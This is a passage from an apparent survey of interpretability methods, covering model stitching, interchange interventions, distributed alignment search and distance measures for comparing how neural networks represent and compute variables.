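Task loss matching, which these numbers seem to favour, has an easier job than direct matching because it only has to make the receiver's output correct. For example, suppose that the receiver's activation is $(a, a)$ and its output is the average of the two coordinates. The sender is the toy network with activation $(a+b,\ a-b)$. Direct matching puts half the sum of the sender's coordinates in both positions, which gives $(a, a)$. For task loss matching, leaving the sender's activation unchanged is just as good, because the average of $a+b$ and $a-b$ is also $a$. The output is then always correct, but the translated activation is always wrong. When $a = 1$, the receiver gets $(2, 0)$ or $(0, 2)$, although on real inputs it only computes $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$.

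### Activations that the receiver never computes

The same thing happens in trained networks. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, and stitched every layer to every other layer, within and between networks. Within one network, each layer should be most similar to itself. When they judged similarity by accuracy after task loss matching, this was true for only 64% of layers in the ResNets and 24% in the transformers. Distant layers often looked as similar to each other as a layer did to itself. They had initialized every map with the direct matching solution, so when they stitched a layer to itself, training started at the identity map, which was already a perfect answer, and moved away from it.

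Direct matching got this right every time, which is not much of an achievement, since the identity map has no error to begin with. Finding the corresponding layer in a different network is a harder test:

| Method | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Task loss matching, accuracy | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, accuracy | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, fitting error | 93% | 25% |
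| CKA | 96% | 35% |

Direct matching is clearly better for the ResNets. For the transformers, stitched accuracy was barely better than guessing with either method, so these results give little reason to trust direct matching to tell a transformer's layers apart.

Balogh and Jelasity suspected that task loss matching was producing activations foreign to the receiver. They trained a detector for each layer to distinguish the receiver's activations on CIFAR-10 images from its activations on unrelated images, then gave the detectors translated activations from CIFAR-10 images. After task loss matching, the detectors could usually distinguish these from the receiver's real ones, often perfectly, even though the stitched networks classified the images very well. After direct matching, the stitched networks had high accuracy only when the translated activations looked normal to the detectors. A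 directly matched map is therefore much less likely to achieve high accuracy through activations foreign to the receiver.

They still consider task loss matching useful as evidence that two layers are incompatible. If a map trained specifically to make the stitched network work fails, a map trained for a stricter goal should fail too. This is reasonable as long as training finds a good map when one exists, but it does not always do so.

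### Stitching networks that share no information

Bansal and colleagues had argued that two networks with the same architecture but very different internal representations would fail to stitch. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested this on networks trained to rely on different features. One ResNet-18 learned to classify handwritten digits on backgrounds of random colour, and another learned to classify the background colour while the digit varied at random. They then trained a map from the colour network's activations to the digit network's on images where every digit had its own colour. At each of the five layers they tried, the stitched network was more accurate than the digit network by itself.

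The colour network's activations might still have contained some information about shape, so Smith and colleagues removed shape altogether. They trained a new sender on plain colour patches and a receiver on greyscale digits, then trained and tested the map on the patches. The stitched network was 100% accurate at every layer, compared with 99.0% for the receiver on its own digits. They then replaced the sender with ten random vectors, added noise to make 6,000 examples around each, and trained a map from these to the receiver. This also reached 100% accuracy.

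Clusters are enough to explain these results. Let the sender's activations for class $c$ lie close to a point $\mu_c$, and suppose that the receiver's later layers answer $c$ whenever they get an activation near $\nu_c$. If the points $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ are linearly independent, as ten random vectors in a large space almost always are, then for any rearrangement $\pi$ of the classes there is a matrix $A$ with

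$$A\mu_c = \nu_{\pi(c)} \quad \text{for every } c.$$

A linear map can therefore assign any answer to any cluster of activations. Smith and colleagues showed this by stitching a digit classifier to itself so that it classified images of 0 as 1, images of 1 as 2, and so on. This worked, especially in later layers. Accuracy fell when they added more noise to the random clusters.

Their results on harder tasks are weaker than the general claim. They stitched an ImageNet classifier, running on ten classes of photographs, into a network that recognises ten bird species from pictures of their songs. Accuracy was 15% at the earliest layer and 88% just before the final classifier, compared with 78% for the birdsong network on its own task. Only the last of the six positions beat that baseline, and there the birdsong network contributes a single linear layer, so the stitched network is hardly more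 than a linear probe. Random clusters stitched into an ImageNet network gave less than 5% accuracy at the first two positions and over 96% from the third onwards. By this standard, one pair failed to stitch at any layer, when a network trained on ImageNet pictures with altered textures was stitched into an ordinary ImageNet network. Smith and colleagues suspect that the altered-texture network was too inaccurate on its own task.

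These classifier experiments trained the map on labels, so they are mainly evidence against task loss matching. Direct matching would presumably have failed on the plain colour patches, because its target would have been the real activations of the digit network, which had never learned to sort colours into classes. Direct matching would help less in the first experiment, where every digit has its own colour, because a map can predict much of the digit network's activation from the colour alone. Testing on images where colour and digit vary independently solves this problem. The stitched network would then classify by colour and the receiver by digit, so they would agree only about a tenth of the time.

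### Fitting the map through the receiver's later layers

Direct matching has its own weakness, because it treats all errors of the same size as equally bad, whatever the receiver does with them. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment*, propose a compromise. Their map has to match the receiver's activations at the stitching layer and also at every later layer up to the second-last. Let $S_l(x)$ be the activation at the receiver's layer $l$ when it runs from the translated activation. The loss is the average over inputs of

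$$\sum_{l \ge j} c_l\, \frac{\lVert S_l(x) - g_{\le l}(x)\rVert}{\lVert g_{\le l}(x)\rVert},$$

usually with equal weights $c_l$. The term for $l = j$ is direct matching, up to scale. The others penalise errors that the receiver goes on to amplify. Labels and final outputs play no part.

In one test, Athanasiadis and colleagues marked each image with a small patch whose appearance or position indicated the class. Neither network had been trained on images with such patches. Maps trained on the task made the stitched network rely on the patches, and its accuracy on clean images fell. Direct matching and the new method both preserved accuracy on clean images. But when the sender was an ImageNet network and the receiver a CIFAR-10 network, their stitches at deeper layers also relied on the patch's position.

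Another test used adversarial images, which contain tiny changes designed to fool a classifier. The ordinary networks in the study got 0% of these right. Athanasiadis and colleagues then trained maps on such images with the task loss. The stitched networks became less accurate on normal images but gained robustness that neither original network had, which means the maps were doing some of the computation themselves.

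Activations from a late layer often stitch well into a much earlier layer, but rarely the other way round. Balogh and Jelasity counted this asymmetry against task loss matching. Athanasiadis and colleagues found the same asymmetry without using the task, and conclude that it is a real property of the networks rather than an artefact. They also report that direct matching, which Balogh and Jelasity fitted on only 100 images, does better with the full training set. They tested only image classifiers, and acknowledge that no ground truth exists for whether two networks are functionally similar.

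Mai and colleagues showed in 2026 that a small error at the stitch can grow in the later layers. They stitched large vision models that differed in both training data and objective, mainly DINOv2, trained on images alone, and SigLIP2, trained on images with text. Each has 24 layers, and the main task was to classify satellite photographs. Direct matching reached a very small error at every stitching position, but the final activations were much further from the receiver's own, especially when the stitch was early and the error had more layers to grow in. Training the map to match the receiver's final activations reduced this gap and raised accuracy at all positions.

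Task loss matching did worst at early layers, although it is supposed to be the lenient method. When DINOv2 was stitched to SigLIP2 at layer 2, task loss matching reached 25% accuracy, while direct matching followed by a linear classifier reached 49%. The training signal had to pass back through 22 frozen layers to reach the map, and Mai and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the optimisation. A failure of task loss matching is therefore weaker evidence of incompatibility than Balogh and Jelasity suggest, at least when the receiving network is deep.

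Most of these maps were small neural networks with one hidden layer. From layer 10 on, linear maps scored within 4 percentage points of these nonlinear maps. At layer 2, the linear map from DINOv2 to SigLIP2 reached 26%, compared with 52% for the nonlinear map.

With a combination of final matching and task training, the stitched networks outperformed both originals. To check that this was not just the effect of an extra trainable layer, Mai and colleagues added the same layer to each network alone. At layer 14, DINOv2 reached 60% and SigLIP2 reached 62% with the added layer, while the two stitched networks reached 68% and 70%. They take this as a sign that the models have complementary strengths. The gain is useful for building a better classifier but less helpful to a claim of correspondence. As they note, a map that perfectly reproduced the receiver's activations would only match the receiver's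 result with its own extra layer, so a better result means that the receiver got something its own activations do not normally provide.

### Language models of different sizes

Chen and colleagues stitched pairs of language models from the same family, fitting the maps in both directions together, without the next-token loss. The table gives their cross-entropy on web text. The number after each model is the layer at which they joined it.

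| Smaller model | Larger model | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller starts, larger finishes | Larger starts, smaller finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 3 | Pythia-160M, 4 | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small, 6 | GPT-2 medium, 10 | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 20 | Gemma-2-9B, 33 | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Uniform guessing among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8, so the linear maps clearly transmit most of the information the receiving models need. Chen and colleagues say that the stitched networks perform close to the original models, and that the weaker model in each pair limits performance. This fits GPT-2, where the larger model finishing from the smaller one's activations does almost exactly as well as the smaller model alone. For Pythia and Gemma, however, the stitched networks do worse than either original model. Gemma-2-9B's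 loss rises by 0.92 when it finishes from the 2B model's activations, so it gives the correct token about 60% less probability than when it runs alone.

Translating the 2B model's activations into the 9B model's space and back barely reduces the 2B model's performance. The translated activations therefore still contain nearly everything the 2B model needs, but the 9B model can't use it well.

To find out which features survive, Chen and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a wide network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few vectors chosen from thousands. Each vector is called a feature, and many of them respond to something recognisable, such as food words or the last comma in a list. To use the smaller model's autoencoder on the larger model, one translates the activation down, applies the autoencoder, and translates the result back up. The maps are affine,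 so the whole chain collapses into a new autoencoder for the larger model. If $W_e$ reads the features, $W_d$ writes them, and $P_\downarrow$ and $P_\uparrow$ are the matrices of the two maps, then

$$W_e' = P_\downarrow W_e, \qquad W_d' = W_d P_\uparrow.$$

The transferred autoencoders left much more of the variance unexplained than the originals did. The unexplained share rose from 21% to 42% for Gemma, from 11% to 39% for GPT-2 and from 17% to 52% for Pythia, partly because of the rank limit on maps from a narrower model. The transferred autoencoders were still good starting points for training, and using them reduced the computation needed to reach high accuracy for Pythia by 30–50%.

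Chen and colleagues then sorted the features into structural and semantic ones. They had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content, and called a feature structural if it responded to every version of a sentence and semantic otherwise. To measure transfer, they checked whether a feature contributed to next-token predictions in the same way in both models. Structural features mostly transferred well, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly. They suggest that larger models use much of their extra space for increasingly specific meanings.

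A few features with known functions kept those functions after transfer. One feature in GPT-2 small switches off an attention head by directing the head's attention to the start of the text, and after transfer it did the same to a head in GPT-2 medium. It also switched on a different head, and Chen and colleagues call this second effect somewhat mysterious.

They also tested directions for languages. Adding a German vector to Gemma's activations makes it answer in German instead of English. A German vector translated from the 9B model worked in 79% of the 2B model's answers, compared with 81% for the 2B model's own vector. For Hungarian, the translated vector worked in 6% of answers and the 2B model's own vector in 72%. Common languages generally transferred better than rare ones, as expected when a least-squares map is fitted to mostly English text.

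These results cover models that share a family, a tokenizer and training data. Transfer was also weaker for vectors that make a chat model follow formatting instructions, possibly because the text used to fit the map contained none of the special tokens that mark chat turns.

### A procedure for testing an interpretation

Most of these problems are avoidable if the researcher does not train the map on the result that stitching is supposed to test.

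1. **Fit the map by direct matching.** The fit should not use labels, the task loss or the receiver's later layers. A good stitched loss is then a finding about the two systems, because nothing in the fitting aimed at it.

2. **Run the stitched network on held-out inputs.** These should include inputs on which variables that usually coincide come apart, like colour and digit. The stitched loss belongs next to the receiver's loss, the sender's loss and the loss with the mean activation, along with the rate of agreement between the stitched network and the receiver. If the sender is an interpretation that covers only part of the computation, the loss will rise even if the interpretation is correct.

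3. **Check that the translated activations look normal to the receiver.** When the receiver is a program, this is simple: a variable that should be 0 or 1 should not arrive as 0.6. For a network, one can compare the lengths of real and translated activations and their variance in each direction, or train a detector. Some difference is unavoidable, since a least-squares prediction has only R² times the variance of its target, and a sensitive detector will notice this even when the map is good. It is more informative to let the receiver run and measure how far each later layer ends up from its usual activation, which is the quantity that Athanasiadis and colleagues train on. If that distance grows from layer to layer, the receiver is amplifying the error.

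4. **If R² is high but the stitched loss is poor, refit the map through the later layers.** Starting from the direct matching solution reduces the risk of an optimisation failure. If the loss recovers while the activations still look normal, the original map probably made small errors in directions to which the receiver is sensitive. If the loss recovers only when the activations become foreign, the map has found a way to drive the receiver, and the result does not support the interpretation.

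## Carrying interventions across the map

Stitching replaces an entire activation, so it cannot show whether a particular variable plays its role in the interpretation. Testing this requires changing only that variable and checking whether the network's output changes as predicted.

A recovery score cannot show whether interventions carry across the map. Suppose a network stores $a$ twice, so that its activation is $(a, a)$, and its output is the second coordinate. A map that reads only the first coordinate recovers $a$ exactly on every input, with an R² of 1, yet changing that coordinate leaves the output unchanged. More data would not help, because any weights on the two coordinates that add up to 1 also recover $a$ exactly.

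### Reading a variable and writing it

Intervening on the first coordinate would make it seem that this network doesn't use $a$, although it uses $a$ through the other coordinate. So an intervention may fail because of the map.

Even when a network stores a variable only once, moving the activation along the weights that read the variable may be the wrong way to change it. Suppose the activation is $(a+b,\ b)$. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives $a$, so the reading weights are $(1, -1)$. An input with $a=-1$ and $b=1$ has the activation $(0, 1)$. To set $a$ to 1, the smallest change that makes the map return 1 moves along the reading weights and produces $(1, 0)$. But if later layers read $b$ from the second coordinate, they now get 0, a value that $b$ never takes. The activation for $a=1$ and $b=1$ is $(2, 1)$, so the right change adds 2 to the first coordinate and leaves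 the second unchanged.

Reading weights have to cancel out everything except $a$, while a writing direction has to leave everything except $a$ as it was. The reverse map, from interpretation to network, is the natural source of writing directions. If it predicts the activation as $Bs + c$, then changing the interpretation's state from $s$ to $s'$ corresponds to

$$h' = h + B(s' - s),$$

which keeps whatever part of $h$ the interpretation doesn't account for. In this example the column of $B$ for $a$ is $(1, 0)$, as it should be. In the earlier toy network, with activation $(a+b,\ a-b)$, the reading and writing directions for $a$ coincide because the directions for $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular.

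The reverse map can also be wrong. If the interpretation omits $b$, and $b$ tends to equal $a$ in the fitting data, the map's column for $a$ will include part of the direction for $b$.

### The interchange procedure

In an interchange intervention, the researcher replaces one variable of the interpretation on a base input with its value on a second, source input, which avoids having to invent a value. The researcher then makes the matching change to the network's activation on the base input and checks whether the interpretation and the network give the same output. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the outputs match.

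Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes "p and q". With True coded as 1 and False as 0, its hidden layer rotates the input by 20°:

$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q,$$

and it answers True if $h_1 + h_2 > 1.8$. The proposed algorithm stores $p$ and $q$ in separate variables and then combines them.

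With (False, True) as the base and (True, True) as the source, replacing the base's $p$ with the source's makes the algorithm output True. To test whether $h_1$ is the network's version of $p$, we replace its base value of $-0.34$ with the source's 0.60. The sum is then 1.54, and the network still outputs False. If we instead undo the rotation first, the coordinates are $p$ and $q$. Replacing $p$ with the source's value and reapplying the rotation gives a sum of 1.88, and the network outputs True.

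Over all 16 pairs of base and source, swapping the rotated coordinate gives the predicted answer every time. Swapping the neuron $h_1$ gives it 15 times (94%), even though the neuron basis is the wrong one. Leaving the network unchanged would give it 12 times, because most swaps don't change the algorithm's answer. Papers should therefore report this baseline next to any score. Including more pairs for which the predicted answer changes makes the test more demanding.

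### Distributed alignment search

In early work such as *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), researchers searched through candidate locations in the network for one that matched each variable. This cannot find a variable that is spread across neurons, as $p$ is in the last example. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead learns a rotation $R$ of the activation and gives each variable its own block of the rotated coordinates. To intervene on one variable, one rotates the base and source activations, copies that variable's block from source to base, and rotates back. If the columns of $P$ are the $k$ perpendicular directions that make up the block, this comes to

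$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + PP^\top(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

Training changes only the rotation, not the network or the algorithm. For each pair, the loss is the cross-entropy between the network's output after the swap and the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap. Gradient descent therefore searches for the subspace whose replacement has the predicted effect, whereas a regression fits the map that best recovers the states.

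The same matrix now both reads and writes, which avoids the mismatch between the two but limits which interventions are possible. With the activation $(a+b,\ b)$, no single direction can swap $a$ without disturbing $b$. Only $(1, 0)$ leaves the second coordinate unchanged, and swapping along it copies the source's $b$ along with its $a$. An invertible linear map that need not preserve angles can separate $a$ from $b$.

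The main test used three-layer networks that solved a hierarchical equality task perfectly. For the algorithm that stores both comparisons, DAS swaps at the first layer reached an accuracy of 1.00 with 16 neurons per layer and 0.99 with 32. Swapping groups of individual neurons reached at most 0.73. At the second layer, DAS reached at most 0.67, presumably because the network had begun to combine the two comparisons by then. A rival algorithm that stores the identity of the first object scored around chance (0.5) everywhere.

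These figures were measured on the data used to train the rotation, and each is the best of three runs. The rotation with the perfect score divided the entire 16-dimensional layer between the two variables, but the score was still 0.97 with only two dimensions per variable. As a control, Geiger and colleagues trained rotations on untrained networks. The score never rose above chance in small networks, but it did in networks whose hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input.

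A second experiment shows that even perfect accuracy can mislead. BERT judged whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, such as "car" in place of "taxi". The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the first word implies the second, and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. At layer 9, with 256 dimensions for each variable, interchange intervention accuracy was 1.00. But Geiger and colleagues then learned a second rotation within the subspace for word implication, and this split the subspace almost perfectly (0.97–0.98) into parts that carried the identities of the two words. The network had apparently stored the words rather than the relation between them. Copying both words from the source also copies their relation, so the swap has the predicted effect whichever of these the subspace stores. In the equality networks, the same check gave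 scores of about 0.5, so the subspace there seems to hold the comparison itself.

### The Alpaca study

In DAS, the researcher chooses how many dimensions each variable gets. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns this number during training. Each variable's block has adjustable boundaries, and a mask that is near 1 inside the block and near 0 outside sets how much of each coordinate to swap. The mask's edges start soft so that gradient descent can move them, then sharpen during training.

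Wu and colleagues applied it to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model that follows instructions. Alpaca had to answer yes if an amount of money lay between two given prices, and no otherwise. It was right 85% of the time. They tested four algorithms, all of which solve the task. The table gives each algorithm's best interchange intervention accuracy across the layers and tokens they tried.

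| Variables in the algorithm | Best accuracy | With a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower price | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower price, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the two prices | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The pair of prices | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca compares the amount with each boundary. The first two algorithms are compatible because the second only adds a variable to the first. In successful runs, each variable needed only 5–10% of the activation's dimensions.

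The tests on new prompts are the most convincing. A rotation trained on one pair of prices scored 0.94 on that pair and 0.95 on a different one. Adding irrelevant text to the prompt, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of yes and no, lowered the best score for the two-variable algorithm only from 0.86 to 0.83. On an untrained model of the same size, Boundless DAS reached up to 69%, compared with 66% for always giving the most common answer, but its score fell to zero on the new prompts. Without these tests, the untrained model's score would look much like those of the two rejected algorithms.

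### Current practice

DAS is still a standard method, used in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026). The second paper examines how a Llama model reasons about cyclic concepts, and it learns only the $k$ directions it needs instead of a full rotation, which for Alpaca had 16.8 million entries. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) found that DAS was the best way to locate a causal variable, while sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons. In a shared task built on that benchmark, submissions with nonlinear maps improved the scores substantially, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). Such gains are hard to interpret because Sutter and colleagues proved that an unrestricted map lets any algorithm pass.

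Real networks often fit an algorithm only in part. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers and tested several accounts of what each layer holds. They could swap each of the three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only the total at layer 11. Between those layers, every account involving a partial sum was only partly accurate, and the most accurate of these used the sum of the first two numbers. They infer that a layer represents different quantities for different inputs, and propose combined algorithms that switch between accounts depending on the input. A combined algorithm that leaves more inputs unexplained is more accurate but is a weaker hypothesis.

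Accuracy was perfect at every layer for the account in which the layer already holds the total, even at early layers where the three numbers were still separate. The same problem arose with BERT. A subspace that contains all three numbers determines their total, so copying it produces the predicted answer. High accuracy for a variable that summarises all the inputs is therefore weak evidence that the network has computed that variable.

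The training objective can also inflate the measured effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares swapping a learned subspace with swapping the whole activation at the same place, which involves no training. Swapping the whole activation often has no more effect than swapping the subspace. For example, let the activation be $(a, a)$ again, but let the output be $2h_1 - h_2$, which equals $a$. When $a$ goes from $-1$ to 1, swapping both coordinates raises the output by 2. Swapping only the first produces $(1, -1)$ and raises the output by 4, because it leaves out the second coordinate's change, which would have lowered the output by 2.

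Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the other way. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source and base activations, and $w$ the gradient of the output, here a difference between two answers' scores. For a single pair, the largest effect that any one direction can have works out as

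$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(w^\top\Delta + \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\big),$$

which is never less than the whole effect $w^\top\Delta$. An objective that keeps rewarding larger effects will move towards this limit. On a sentiment task, a direction learned by DAS at the last activation of Qwen2.5-0.5B had three times the effect of replacing the entire input. Across six small models the factor ranged from 2.0 to 4.8.

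Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, to target the effect of replacing the input. Inside the networks, ordinary DAS also found effects at places where swapping the whole activation had no significant effect. Interchange intervention accuracy can miss such an excess because it measures only whether the answer is right. It therefore makes sense to report the effect of swapping the whole activation alongside the effect of swapping the learned part.

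### One alignment per network

When the interpretation is itself a network, the source activation can come from the other system. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, learns a rotation with a scale factor, $Q_i$, for each network $i$. Each $Q_i$ sends activations to a common space in which the first few coordinates should hold the same variable for all networks. If $D$ selects those coordinates, the intervention on network $i$ with a source from network $j$ is

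$$h_i' = Q_i^{-1}\big((I-D)\,Q_i h_i + D\,Q_j h_j\big),$$

with zeros added or rows removed if the widths differ. The two networks may be the same, in which case this is an ordinary DAS swap. Training averages the loss over all directions, including swaps within each network, and the reported accuracy is that of the worst direction. Ten networks need ten matrices, while ordinary stitching needs one for each of the 90 ordered pairs.

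Grant tested the method mainly on counting networks, which read a series of tokens and then have to produce the same number of response tokens. Some were GRUs, recurrent networks that pass a single state vector from one token to the next, and others were two-layer transformers. Two correlational measures, CKA and representational similarity analysis, showed considerable similarity between the GRUs' and transformers' hidden states, but swaps between the two kinds of network had low accuracy. Earlier work had found that such transformers recompute the count from the preceding tokens at every step, so changing one activation doesn't change the count that later steps use.

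Another of Grant's comparisons is less persuasive. Representational similarity analysis gave a low score for the input embeddings of GRUs that differed only in their random seed, although swaps worked well. But he notes that the score rose nearly to its maximum when he used ordinary correlation instead of rank correlation, so the low score was partly due to that choice.

Stitching worked almost perfectly between two of these GRUs even when the map could transmit only two dimensions, while DAS and Model Alignment Search needed about four. Stitching has the easier task because its map can draw on parts of the sender's activation that the sender never uses. It also overwrites the receiver's whole activation, so it needs only one activation that works for each output. In Model Alignment Search, the swapped part has to work alongside the rest of the receiver's own activation.

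The method can also transfer one variable between networks with different tasks. Grant trained further GRUs to produce the count modulo 4, or the count rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. DAS located a count in each, but swapping counts between networks with different tasks was less accurate, so these networks seem to encode numbers differently. Among copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, those trained to be toxic matched one another better than they matched those trained to be nontoxic. The nontoxic copies did not match one another significantly better than they matched the toxic ones.

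Model Alignment Search still fits its maps to the networks' outputs, so part of the objection to task loss matching applies to it too. The objection is most serious when $D$ selects everything relevant to behaviour, because the swap then only has to produce the right answer. Transferring a specific variable, such as the count, is a stricter test.

### A system that can only be recorded

Neuroscientists can usually record from a brain but cannot replace part of its activity, so nobody can run swaps into it during training. A map trained only on swaps from the brain into an artificial network may fail in the other direction. Grant's variant adds a target for the missing direction. The interpretation specifies which values its variables should have after each swap into the recorded system. One searches the recordings for an activation with exactly those values, which Grant calls a counterfactual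 latent vector. The extra loss penalises the distance and the angle between this vector and the activation the swap would produce.

Grant tried this on two GRUs, treating one as if he could only record from it, and then performed the forbidden swaps to check the result. On those swaps, the variant did better than a map trained on behaviour alone or one trained only to match the recorded vectors. It also did as well as the full method in the permitted direction. But Grant chose the training step, and apparently other settings, using accuracy on the forbidden swaps. Someone with real brain recordings could not do this, and Grant accepts that checking such a map requires some way of stimulating the brain.

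### Activations outside the normal range

An intervention may produce an activation that no input would. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give a geometric reason. Suppose a class's activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is $1.41r$ from the origin and so outside the disc. If one tries enough pairs, the same happens for every shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes. They also tested three methods in practice (adding the average difference between two classes, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and Boundless DAS) and found that all three moved activations away from their normal distribution.

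This deviation is harmless to many claims when it doesn't change what later layers compute. If the next layer multiplies by $W$ and the deviation $v$ satisfies $Wv = 0$, then $W(h+v) = Wh$. Similarly, if later layers use only the sign of a variable, a swap may combine a magnitude from one kind of input with a context from another, a pairing that never occurs naturally, without changing any later computation. But whether a deviation is harmless depends on the claim, because one that cancels out by the final output may still falsify a claim about the layers in between.

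An intervention misleads when it creates an unusual activation that switches on something normally inactive. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a network with three hidden units. The first holds the input $x$ but has no connection to the output, the second is always 0, and the third holds $x$ and passes it on. Suppose the output is $2h_2 + h_3$, and we swap in the activation from a source input $x'$ along the direction that combines the first two units equally. Because the first unit varies with the input, the swap changes both units by $(x'-x)/2$, which changes the output by $x'-x$. Swapping the third unit, which is the one the network uses, has exactly the same effect on the output. Removing the disconnected unit from the direction reveals the problem. Only the second unit remains, and swapping it does nothing because it is 0 on both inputs.

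Grant and colleagues construct a case with ReLU units. Class A has activations $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, and class B has $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$. One unit in the next layer computes $\max(0,\ h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4)$, which is 0 for all four activations. The average difference between the classes is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Adding it to the first class B activation gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$, and the network outputs A. But the only active unit is the one that was 0 on every natural input, so the successful intervention doesn't show how the network normally recognises class A.

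They add that the effect disappears if one moves the altered activation to the nearest average of natural class A activations, and they take this as confirmation. This is weak confirmation because the move ends at the midpoint of the two class A activations, which is a point the network does not classify as A. The effect also disappears for the second class B activation, even though the intervention there works entirely through a normally active unit.

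An unusual activation can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, the altered activation produces the answer A until a context variable exceeds 0.75. Above that value it produces a third answer, C, which no natural activation would produce there. Nobody can check every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend measuring how far interventions move activations from normal and testing the interventions in varied contexts.

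As a partial remedy, they add Grant's loss for recorded systems to ordinary DAS. The target for each swap is the average of natural activations in which the variables have the values the swap should produce. In the Alpaca task, a small weight on this loss brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without reducing interchange intervention accuracy. On an artificial task with ten classes, a version applied only to the variables' subspaces cut the measured deviation from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 0.99. The rotations trained with this version also worked better on classes held out from training.

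A hidden unit may still have become active even when the deviation is smaller, as Grant and colleagues acknowledge. The loss also requires natural examples of every combination of values that a swap can produce. In hierarchical equality, all four combinations of $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ occur. If two variables always coincide in the data, the loss has no natural activation to use as a target for a swap that separates them.

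## Testing whether two networks share an interpretation that nobody has written down

An interchange intervention changes one variable of an interpretation, so someone must first specify the variables. Nobody has done this for most of what a large network does. Sun and Toneva therefore ask the narrower question of whether two networks compute their outputs in the same way, whatever that way is.

### Comparing sets of implementations

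Researchers usually look for an interpretation either by proposing an algorithm and searching the network for its variables, or by isolating a circuit and then trying to explain it. Méloux and colleagues described a many-to-many relation between algorithms and circuits, so neither method leads to a unique answer.

Two networks can use different methods to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. One might sort the list and check the result, while another looks for duplicates. A third could do both and average the two answers, so both descriptions would fit it. Sun and Toneva use this construction to prove that any two circuits with the same outputs are both abstractions of some third circuit. Two such circuits also share one very crude interpretation, a single step from input to output. So if an interpretation could have any level of detail,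 "sharing an interpretation" would mean no more than "giving the same outputs". To avoid this, Sun and Toneva fix the interpretation's variables in advance, along with a class of maps that may translate a network's variables into them.

An implementation of an interpretation is then any circuit that the interpretation describes under one of these maps, with an output error below a fixed limit $\eta$. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. To allow for near misses, let $I_1$ and $I_2$ be the two sets of implementations, and let $d(F,G)$ be the distance between implementations $F$ and $G$. Sun and Toneva measure how far apart the interpretations are by the Hausdorff distance between the sets:

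$$d_{\mathrm{interp}} = \max\Big(\sup_{F\in I_1}\inf_{G\in I_2} d(F,G),\ \sup_{G\in I_2}\inf_{F\in I_1} d(F,G)\Big).$$

In words, one finds the implementation of either interpretation that is furthest from every implementation of the other, and measures that gap. The interpretive compression $\kappa$ is the largest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation. A very detailed interpretation has few implementations and a small $\kappa$. An interpretation that consists of a single step from input to output has the largest possible $\kappa$, because every network that gives the right answers implements it.

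### A distance built from linear maps

Nobody can list every implementation, so the practical test draws a few and compares their activations. Let $H_i$ be the activations of all layers of network $i$, joined into one long vector for each input. The distance between two networks is

$$d_{\mathrm{repr}} = \max\Big(\inf_{\lVert A\rVert_{\mathrm{op}}\le 1}\lVert AH_1-H_2\rVert,\ \inf_{\lVert B\rVert_{\mathrm{op}}\le 1}\lVert H_1-BH_2\rVert\Big).$$

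$A$ and $B$ are linear maps without a constant term, and "inf" means the smallest error that an allowed map can approach. The limit on the operator norm means that no map may lengthen a vector. The other bars denote a direct-sum norm, which combines the errors of the separate layers into one number (one of the proofs uses the largest error). Because the layers form a single vector, there is no need to pair layers of one network with layers of the other, but the distance does not reflect the order in which the layers compute things.

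*On Affine Homotopy Between Language Encoders* (2024), which inspired the definition, points out that one network may predict a second much better than the second predicts the first. The definition therefore takes the worse of the two directions.

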